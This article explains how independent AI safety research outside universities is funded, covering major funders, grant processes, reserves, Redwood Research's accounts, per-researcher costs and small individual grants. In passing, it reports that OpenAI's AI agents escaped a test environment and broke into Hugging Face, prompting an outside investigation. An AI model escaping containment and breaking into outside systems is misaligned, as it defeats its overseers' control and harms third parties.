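# Funding AI safety research outside universities: nonprofits, think tanks, earned income and the limits on what they can absorb

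## What is independent AI safety research, and who pays for it?

Independent AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, done outside universities and the companies that build the leading AI models. Some researchers do technical work, such as testing whether a model deceives its operators, trying to work out what happens inside a neural network, or looking for ways to use AI systems safely without fully trusting them. The rest work on forecasting and on policy, such as what governments should require of AI companies.

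Philanthropists pay for most of this work. In 2014 nearly all AI safety research of any kind came from two institutes that spent $1.75 million between them. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had operated on about $500,000 a year around 2011, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In 2026 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field.

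### Why pay for it outside universities and companies?

AI companies have the closest access to the most capable models, but they also have a commercial interest in what their researchers find. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, argued in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government will not move fast enough and that we would not necessarily want the companies to regulate themselves. The US and British governments have AI safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep staff. Berger said philanthropy can pay for the expertise in the meantime, and regulators can hire the experts later.

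OpenAI needed such expertise in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It called in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant in the title came from Coefficient in November 2025. Donors had therefore already paid for a team that could provide outside scrutiny, although OpenAI still decided whom to let in.

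Universities are also independent, but they are slow and pay less. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) points out that grant money usually takes several months to get through university administration. Pay has since become the bigger problem. In June 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) listed economists and philosophers who had just left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Median pay for US professors in such fields ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. An independent institute can offer a critic of the companies a better salary than a university does, but it cannot match the access that comes with working at one of those companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI that month, argued that decisions made inside the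 companies, out of public view, will matter more than most people realise.

### The main arrangements

Research nonprofits such as Redwood employ scientists and pay them mostly from grants. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI support policy researchers in much the same way. Researchers without an employer can live on individual grants, often from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant is $25,000 according to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025). A few firms pay for research with earned income (money from selling services or products) or with investors' money, as Conjecture did after raising $25 million in venture capital. People can also take ordinary well-paid jobs and use their wages to fund their own research time or donate to other people's research, which is known as earning to give.

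### How donors judge where money can go

To turn money into research, an institute has to find and train people and give them managers and office space. The absorptive capacity of an institute, or of a whole field, is the amount of extra money it can turn into useful work in a given period. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that new research centres had won large grants but would spend less than planned if they hired slowly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the same reason for expanding its grants before an expected wave of new donors: organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

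Room for more funding, a related idea seen from the donor's side, is the gap between what an organisation has and what it could spend well. Suppose an institute could make good use of $2 million more this year, and another donor has already promised $1.5 million. Its absorptive capacity is $2 million, but it has room for only $500,000 from the next donor. The gap can open quickly across a field. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021 as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger funders. By 2025, many strong applicants were outgrowing what the fund could give them.

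Funders judge whether a grant would be well spent against a funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar at which they will make a grant. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. Lowering the bar would give the same applicants more room for more funding, even if nothing about them changed. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to the bar. McAleese reports that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another, and the mix of applicants may explain as much of the difference as the fund's standards do.

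Grants also differ in how much freedom they give the recipient. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name until November 2025) gave the research group Epoch AI $6.9 million as general support, which an organisation may spend as it sees fit. That November it gave EleutherAI a restricted grant of $2.6 million for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models. General support can cover rent, a bad year or a change of plan, while a restricted grant gives the donor more say over the work.

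US tax law adds another set of limits. Most research nonprofits are 501(c)(3) charities, which may do only limited lobbying and whose donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, but gifts to it are generally not deductible. Some money therefore cannot fund some work, regardless of the work's quality. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* advises small donors that large funders have most of the obvious causes covered, but that some partisan groups, and especially candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money.

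### The main funders

Most of the large funders grew out of early technology fortunes or effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. The figures below are as of August 2026, except for Coefficient's, which are its own from September. They cover only AI safety, as far as it can be separated out.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
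|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking organisation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies | $30M | $100M |
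| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focused on academic research | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $10M a year | about $10M a year |
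| Manifund | Public platform for small, fast grants | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | $0 | $4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, often to individuals | about $3M a year | about $3M a year |

Most of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and some are weak. The $350 million for Longview is double the rise in a running total on its website between December and June. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million of grants announced so far and a spending plan for all its causes. Together these two rows make up a third of the 2026 column. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million is the midpoint of the $20 million to $40 million range given in Shapira (2026), *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, only the money raised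 is public, about $30 million over three years.

The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025 through a programme for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). None of that counts here as AI safety funding, so its figure is zero. The foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The stake was worth around $130 billion by March 2026. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across health, jobs, AI safety and other areas.

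*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports over $1 billion for 2025 across all of Coefficient's causes, from malaria to farm animals, whereas the more than $1 billion expected in 2026 is for AI safety alone. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion in total this year, and TNW notes that $1 billion of it goes to global health charities. Together with the AI safety money and $150 million for biosecurity, that exceeds the stated total. Presumably a commitment made in 2026 can be paid out over several years, so the AI safety figure will overstate what grantees spend this year.

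Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons draws on the Long-Term Future Fund. This double counting comes from regranting, in which a donor gives a sum to a trusted person or organization who then decides on the smaller grants. The five small funds other than Coefficient make up only about 2% of the 2026 column, so the effect on the total is minor.

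The omissions are probably larger. The table has no row for the Astralis Foundation, which is distributing about $10 million with Macroscopic through its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the US and China can do. It also leaves out governments, individual donors, the companies' own safety teams, and future donations from Anthropic's co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares in the newly listed company.

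All of this funding comes from the West. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety work in China has almost no funding, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard for even willing donors to fund an independent organisation.

### Growth since 2014

Several people have tried to calculate a total for the whole field, but each defined the field differently. The 2024 total below comes from EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which credits it to McAleese's overview.

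| Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | Spending on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines, universities and companies included (Centre for Effective Altruism) |
| 2016 | $6.6M | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5M | The same, as a forecast |
| 2023 | about $80M | AI safety grants from the three largest funds then active (McAleese) |
| 2024 | $110M–$130M | Philanthropic funding (EA Crux Project) |
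| 2025 | about $500M | Sum of the funders listed above |
| 2026 | about $1.8B | The same, as a forecast |

These figures were counted in different ways. The early ones count money when researchers spent it, and the later ones count grants when funders made them. McAleese leaves out work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, and his main tally also excludes the companies, whose safety teams he separately valued at about $32 million a year. The counting changes most between 2024 and 2025. Coefficient now says it alone committed $168 million in 2024, more than the tally for all philanthropy that year, so some of the apparent fourfold jump comes from the change in counting. Coefficient's numbers are a safer measure of growth because one organisation produced them all. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which would be about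 six times the 2024 amount.

Critics of the field define it in yet another way. Fortune (2025) describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who attributes more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. Her figure is cumulative, and the groups she tracks include hundreds that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI.

### How many people do the work?

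The most detailed count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time AI safety staff, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and the like. A similar count in 2022 found 400. The 2025 count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it omits people who do such work elsewhere. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* compares it with an estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which includes more researchers at companies and universities.

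The list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, 10 technical staff when it had about 18, and it omits many Chinese groups. It also counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, although perhaps only a quarter of them study the risks of advanced AI, and it includes one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice.

Safety staff at companies are the hardest to count. The list has 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn and other public sources for Parmy Olson's March 2026 Mint column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Its count was broad and included security staff and temporary fellows. The three larger companies all still said the result was too low,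 but none gave a better number.

Far fewer than 1,100 people do independent research. In 2025, roughly half of the 600 technical staff worked outside companies, university groups and government institutes. Several of these independent employers have since received far larger grants, and Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity. Still, the workforce has grown much more slowly than funding. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, while Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026.

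## How do nonprofit institutes and think tanks pay for researchers?

Nonprofit institutes tend to pay their researchers from a few large grants. The director has to persuade a funder, hire people for as long as the grant lasts, and start asking again before it runs out. Think tanks go through the same cycle, although some also earn money from government contracts.

### From first conversation to payment

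Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, describes how it makes grants in *Grantmaking Process*. Most grants begin with an invitation. An employee called the grant investigator finds a promising person or organisation, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient also runs occasional open calls, such as *Project Tailwind*, which looks for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects.

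If the senior colleagues are interested, the investigator usually spends one to three months finding out exactly what the institute wants to do, what could go wrong, and what it would do with a larger or smaller sum. Answering these questions takes the institute about 20 hours. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months and require more of the institute's time. Senior staff then decide, often within a week or two. Occasionally they change the proposal first, for example by adding money for another employee.

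Once Coefficient has conditionally approved a grant, it generally recommends it to another body, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and makes the payment. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 40 days for a foreign one. A group that does not yet legally exist can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and handles payroll and compliance for the group.

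Together, these stages take roughly two to four months for an ordinary grant to a US institute, from the start of the investigation to payment, and five to seven months for a complex one. Coefficient can move much faster when it wants to. Resolution is a new institute that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after Resolution's first conversation with the funder.

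Other funders investigate less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on recommenders, who read applications part-time. One of them, Zvi, worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every exciting application, so he fell back on rules of thumb. This probably favours institutes whose work is quick to explain.

### Spending the money and asking for more

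Some grants come with conditions about growth. Resolution's grant from Coefficient has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient therefore avoids paying in full for a team that Resolution might fail to recruit, but Resolution has to plan for a team without knowing its final budget.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, an institute cannot use a grant for expenses from before the grant's official start date. An institute that wants to hire while it waits for the paperwork must pay the new employee from other money. Most grants also have an end date, and an institute with a restricted grant must return whatever it has not spent or formally committed by then, unless Coefficient agrees to an extension.

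Coefficient supervises grants lightly between investigations. It does not require written reports by default, and the investigator typically asks for an update every six months. Renewing a grant requires another investigation, which focuses on what the institute has achieved since the last one and is sometimes quicker.

Coefficient Giving has published more detail about renewals in its animal welfare fund, though its AI safety teams may do things differently. According to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the standard grant lasts two years, and the fund aims to begin the renewal investigation at least three months before the grant ends. The applicant may submit a higher and a lower budget, but one of them must be no larger than its current budget. If the fund decides not to renew, it often funds the grantee for one more year at the same annual level, though it does not promise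 to.

If the renewal investigation takes all three months left on the grant, and approval and payment take another five weeks, the institute has to find five weeks of salaries elsewhere. It also has to decide whether to warn its staff that their jobs may be about to end.

Institutes keep reserves to cover gaps in funding. People usually measure them in months of spending, so an institute with $3 million in hand that spends $250,000 a month has a 12-month reserve. Restricted grants do not count, because the institute cannot use them to cover a gap.

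Zvi argues that reserves and long commitments also improve the research. He thinks people who must keep justifying themselves to funders get distracted and drift towards work that others can easily judge. He contrasts this with his own blog, which anonymous donors support with essentially no conditions. That is one person's experience, but a two-year reserve would plainly let a researcher start projects that a two-month reserve would not.

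### What happened to Redwood's revenue?

Multi-year grants make a nonprofit's accounts easy to misread. Under US accounting rules, a charity generally records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor commits to it, even if the money is for later years. Suppose an institute receives an unconditional $6 million grant to cover three years and spends $2 million each year. It reports revenue of $6 million in the first year and zero in the next two. Its accounts therefore show a $4 million surplus followed by two annual losses of $2 million, even though its work and staff stayed the same.

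Redwood Research, the institute that helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, is a good test case. The table uses figures from *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of US nonprofits' tax filings. Net assets are what Redwood owned minus what it owed. They are only a rough measure of reserves, because they can include money a donor has promised but not yet paid.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at end of year | Months of spending covered |
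|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90M | $2.34M | $11.56M | 59 |
| 2022 | $12.05M | $12.76M | $10.85M | 10 |
| 2023 | $10.04M | $12.59M | $8.30M | 8 |
| 2024 | $0.02M | $2.92M | $6.50M | 27 |

Redwood's revenue in 2024 was $22,060, down from $10 million the year before. Someone who saw only that column might think that the institute had collapsed. But Redwood ended 2024 with enough to cover more than two years at its current rate of spending, a much stronger position than it had been in a year earlier. (The net assets for 2024 are $1.1 million higher than revenue and spending alone would produce, so there must have been some other adjustment to the accounts.)

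The timing of grants explains the missing revenue. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, first gave Redwood four grants totaling $9.42 million. In August 2022 it gave another $10.7 million to cover 18 months. If Redwood recorded that whole grant at once, the grant made up almost 90% of the year's contributions, even though more than two thirds of the 18 months fell after the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy later gave another $5.3 million. All of this money was general support, so Redwood could carry it forward. In 2024 Redwood recorded less than $10,000 in contributions and operated on money it already had.

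Redwood did become much smaller, though it was not running out of money. It spent 77% less in 2024 than in 2023, a drop that timing does not explain. Its salary bill fell from $3.3 million to about $740,000, and at least four of its technical staff left during 2023. Redwood had also been running Constellation, a large shared office used by several other organisations. Some of its managers received part of their 2023 pay from a related organisation, which suggests the office was moving to a separate legal entity.

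Commercial sites that summarise tax filings can get this wrong in either direction. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reports a "relatively dramatic decline in revenue" in 2022. Revenue fell by 13% that year, while Redwood's spending rose more than fivefold.

If Redwood had kept spending at the 2024 rate and received nothing else, it would still have had about 17 months of reserves when its $36 million grant came in November 2025. The grant would cover 12 years of spending at the 2024 rate, or just under three years at the 2023 rate, so Redwood and Coefficient presumably expect the institute to grow a lot. Redwood's reported revenue may be very high for 2025, and could then fall close to zero again in 2026 without anything having gone wrong.

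FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it had secured over $30 million from a diverse group of funders during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). According to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, $28.7 million of that came from a single three-year grant from Coefficient. That grant provides about $10 million a year, and if the total was only a little over $30 million, it made up around 95% of the money. The announcement presents diversified funding as a source of resilience, but FAR.AI would struggle to get through the loss of its largest funder on the remaining 5%.

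Relying on one donor can also cause a tax problem. A US research institute normally has to show broad public support to keep its status as a public charity, which has advantages over private foundation status. Coefficient tells grantees that its grants count as public support if they come through its accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, but not if they come from the Good Ventures Foundation, even though the donors are the same.

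### The cost of one researcher

Redwood's filings are a starting point for estimating how much it costs an institute to employ one more technical researcher for a year. In 2024 its chief scientist earned $314,922 and its CEO earned $272,164. A member of the technical staff who left in July had earned $141,452 by then, equivalent to about $242,000 a year. The budget below uses the $242,000 figure.

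| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $242,000 | Redwood researcher, 2024, scaled up to a full year |
| Benefits and payroll tax | $21,000 | $7,000 of other compensation at the same rate, plus about $14,000 in employer's tax |
| Management | $47,000 | One sixth of the Redwood CEO's pay and benefits |
| Computing | $50,000 | Assumption |
| Office and administration | $54,000 | 15% of the items above |
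| **Total** | **$414,000** | |

The full cost of a researcher is about 1.7 times the salary. The 15% for indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, is Coefficient's usual limit for organisations other than universities. An institute with an expensive office might need more and have to find the difference elsewhere. The management share assumes one manager for every six researchers, but a new institute with inexperienced staff might need twice as much supervision.

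Two rough checks give somewhat lower figures. Redwood spent $12.8 million in 2022 and had 38 employees, which is about $336,000 per employee. This average includes support staff, who tend to earn less than researchers, but also the cost of office space for outsiders. FAR.AI wants to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 within a year. If its three-year grant paid only for 30 researchers, each would cost about $319,000 a year. But the grant also has to pay for a governance team and for training fellows, and FAR.AI has some other income.

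Computing is the least certain cost. A researcher who mostly thinks and writes may need very little, while testing the newest AI models can be expensive. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers from Redwood and METR used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits in one investigation. Divided among the three people who worked at OpenAI's offices, this is about $133,000 each. A researcher who used that much in a year would cost about $510,000 in total, even with no other computing.

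If a researcher costs $414,000 a year, the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant of $25,000 would employ one for three weeks. Resolution's base grant would employ about 260 for a year, nearly as many as the roughly 300 technical staff at all independent groups in 2025. Resolution will get fewer years of work for its money because it plans to use a lot of computing and to pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer. It still will not offer anything to match the shares that the leading AI companies give their employees.

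### How think tanks differ

Think tanks mainly produce advice for officials, who have more to read than they have time for. Even good advice achieves little if no official reads it, so think tanks need a good reputation and access to decision-makers, and they spend money on both. A technical institute depends less on its reputation, because other researchers can check its experiments even if they have never heard of it.

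The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has advised senior officials on AI and biosecurity for several years. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes a $100,000 grant to the centre in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The grant pays for opinion polls and communications rather than research in the usual sense. It is meant to help protect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models and has been losing political support. The centre's press team has already placed stories in the *Financial Times* and on BBC Radio. A donor who wanted to pay only for researchers would have rejected the proposal, but the government would have little use for research on how to test models if it closed the institute that tests them.

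Governments want outside help because their AI testing agencies are short of staff. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 for work on how AI models manipulate people, so that the EU's AI Office would have tests ready before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If the usual grant process had taken four months longer, some of the work would have missed that deadline. Neither organization is mainly a think tank, but think tanks face the same timing problem.

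Think tanks also differ in who pays them. RAND, a large American research nonprofit, does most of its work for US government agencies but also accepts philanthropic grants. Government contracts bring steady income and regular contact with officials, but the agency usually chooses the question. Grants let a think tank study problems that no agency has asked about yet, as was the case with advanced AI for many years.

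The Center for Security and Emerging Technology relied much more on philanthropy. It opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy for five years, or $11 million a year. It now makes grants itself, and FAR.AI counts it among its principal supporters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to the survival of civilisation, is much smaller. By June 2022 it had received nearly $450,000 in total from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. At the cost worked out above, that would pay for one technical researcher for 13 months. Policy research needs less computing, so the money would last somewhat longer, but an institute of this size cannot afford both a press team and a staff of researchers.

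Being part of a university affects both an institute's funding and its reputation. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at the University of Oxford and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Coefficient's 2024 figures suggest that such a move can speed up payment. The median wait was 76 days for universities outside the US and 40 days for other foreign nonprofits. Inside the US, the medians were 50 and 22 days. Coefficient also caps universities' indirect cost charges at 10%, whereas other organisations can usually charge 15%.

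An independent think tank can also set its own salaries and hire without a faculty's approval, but it must run its own payroll, find its own lawyers and earn a reputation without a university's name on its reports. The Georgetown centre stayed within its university. For an organisation whose readers are officials in Washington, a well-known local university's name may well be worth waiting a few extra weeks to hire. The name may also offer some protection when politicians attack a think tank over its funders.

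### Governments as donors

Governments pay for independent research through grants as well as contracts. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put the fund's total at more than £27 million in February 2026, including OpenAI's contribution. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get computing and expert advice. At the cost per researcher worked out above, the smallest grant would employ one researcher for about two months and the largest for three years. Grants of this size suit a defined project at an existing institute or university better than the launch of a new institute.

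In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. This is more than Resolution's entire grant, even after conversion into US dollars. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI systems and restrain them when they act on their own. It will use the money to hire more researchers and secure computing power, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site.

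Besides safety research, the two governments are also getting a LawZero office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will build with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the funding as an investment in the country's own AI capacity. A philanthropist would have less reason to care where the computers were. These terms may not burden LawZero much, since it already has close ties to Mila, the Quebec AI institute where it started, and needs the computing anyway.

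LawZero has said that it chose to be a nonprofit so that neither markets nor governments could pressure it. Being a nonprofit keeps investors out, but it gives less protection from governments that supply C$300 million. LawZero will have relied on that money to hire people and build infrastructure, and may need the next Canadian and German ministers to agree to more.

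## Can a researcher work alone on grants?

A researcher without an employer can live on grants, though usually not for long. One grant tends to cover a few weeks to a year, and the largest funders seldom make grants that small. Coefficient's main AI fund made 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund supported researchers who worked alone. Its managers argued in *A qualitative case for LTFF* that many technical researchers had no other obvious place to apply. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million, before closing in August 2026. It had made 100 to 200 grants a year in earlier years, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, worth $1.2 million. Several newer programmes make small grants, including the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as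 a successor.

### Applying and getting paid

The quickest grants require little paperwork. An applicant for one of BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* spends about 15 minutes describing a plan and a budget, and hears back in about five days. BlueDot then runs checks and pays a lump sum of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs as well as computing or travel. The grantee sends a short report within 60 days of finishing. The programme's first 77 grants totalled just over $50,000 and mostly paid for computing, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. By late November 2026 the programme had made 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million.

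Someone who wants to leave a job needs more than that. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 for a period of full-time work, and BlueDot interviews the applicants it is considering. The money is a fellowship grant, not a salary or a payment for services. BlueDot is British and does not issue the forms American employers and clients use to report payments, so grantees have to work out what tax they owe themselves. A grantee who finds a full-time job partway through returns the remaining money.

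Some donors can only give to charitable causes, and an individual is not a charity. A fiscal sponsor can take the donation instead, confirm that the project counts as charitable, check the recipient and send the money on. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, arranges this for individuals. If the work does not qualify as charitable, a separate company can sign a contract with the researcher, using money from donors who can also fund non-charitable work. Donors pay a 3% fee for the platform, which includes these services, and another 2% for the people who evaluate applications, so a $30,000 grant costs them $31,500.

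Even a sponsor cannot send money everywhere. Habryka has found it almost impossible to make grants to people in Russia or India, and BlueDot excludes 23 countries and territories, including China. One researcher in India suggested that a research contract might work where a grant does not, because Indian law treats payment for services differently from a foreign donation. Habryka said he would look into it.

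### Size, speed and who decides

The Long-Term Future Fund responded fairly quickly in its busier years. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days in the period to April 2023. Some of the fund's replacements are faster.

| Programme | Usual size | Time to a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | $5,000–$200,000 | 29 days (median to April 2023) | Mostly part-time fund managers |
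| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Full-time staff at EA Funds |
| Manifund regrantors | $5,000–$50,000 | Often days | A single regrantor |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | BlueDot staff |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | BlueDot staff |
| grantmaking.ai (one round, July 2026) | $5,000–$50,000 | About 2 weeks after the priority deadline | Three reviewers |
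| Lightcone Commons | No set range | About 2 months after the first deadline | Funders, usually guided by evaluators |

Manifund's regrantors are experts with their own budgets, typically $100,000 or more, and each can approve a grant without asking a committee. This works best for a researcher whom a regrantor already knows, but anyone can post a public proposal on Manifund and hope that a regrantor notices it.

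Lightcone Commons combines many people's judgements. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders decide which evaluators to follow. Suppose one funder has $3 million, another has $1 million, and both want a researcher to get $40,000. They split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so the first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. If only the second wants the researcher to get $50,000, it pays the extra $10,000 alone.

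Lightcone expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, roughly double its original estimate. It planned to announce recommendations around 23 October but had published no results by 1 November, although at least one grantee had heard by then. For researchers who cannot wait for a round, some funders give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. If the researcher wins money in the next round, the first part of it repays the grantor. The grantor takes the risk that the round will not fund the project.

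Some of these programmes share evaluators or advisers. The three reviewers for grantmaking.ai, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, are also Manifund regrantors. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, evaluates applications for Lightcone and advises the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone has also imported applications from three of the other programmes, which saves researchers from rewriting the same proposal. But because of this overlap, researchers have fewer independent chances of funding than the number of programmes suggests.

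The odds of getting a grant can also be poor. In one round, grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of $30,303. Most of the 91 applications its reviewers endorsed got no money from that round.

### Working without an employer

Individual grants are cheap for donors. In 2023 two of Manifund's regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of independent research, which is $50,000 a year. A more generous grant in 2025 paid $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research, or $128,000 a year. Even that is less than a third of the roughly $414,000 that an institute spends on a technical researcher. Donors save partly because the researcher has no manager and partly because the researcher pays for things like insurance or a desk.

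Grants also let people start before they have a record in the field. BlueDot does not require previous AI safety work if an applicant can show strong work of a similar kind. An institute would take a much bigger risk by hiring the same person on a full salary.

Independent researchers can choose their own topics, but a grant gives them less freedom than it seems to. One volunteer who replied to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* was doing safety projects alongside a full-time job. They felt freer to think because they were under no pressure to produce something good or find work immediately. They wrote that a $5,000 grant would not help, but that they would quit their job if funders pledged enough to live on. The organisers suggested applying for the full amount, perhaps $30,000 for six months. Towards the end of those six months, the volunteer would face the pressure they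 had avoided by keeping their job.

Lightcone's first round allowed two months for a decision and up to another month for payment, so a researcher on a six-month grant who wanted no gap in income would have to apply again after three months. Funders can also pause grantmaking, as EA Funds did in June and July 2025. An institute can draw on its reserves when this happens, but an individual has only savings. EA Funds acknowledges that people who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job.

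The cost of computing is another problem. Outside researchers in the investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents used an average of $133,000 each in computing credits, more than four times the average grant from grantmaking.ai. Some money for computing is also closed to people working alone. Mercor, an AI data company, has committed $5 million to safety research, but it pays the researcher's institution.

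Some people advise against independent research altogether. They argue that working in a team is more productive and more fun, and that good engineers who would happily join an institute will not leave a secure job to work alone. On this view, individual grants are a stopgap for a field with too few employers.

### Where grantees went next

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes what happened after some of its early grants. Bloom used his six months to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability research, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 to do research for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. He called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

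Manifund's biggest success is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors and later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if those grants had bought a stake, it would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount. That figure reflects how much money the group's successor raised, rather than how much good research it did.

Manifund also picked these successes itself. Its regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to *Where regrantors give*, and most of those grants do not appear in the follow-up. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few big successes making up for the rest.

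Most of the successful grantees stopped working alone after independent research led them into institutions. Bloom joined a government institute, while Long and the founders of Timaeus built organisations.

### Why small grants take so much attention

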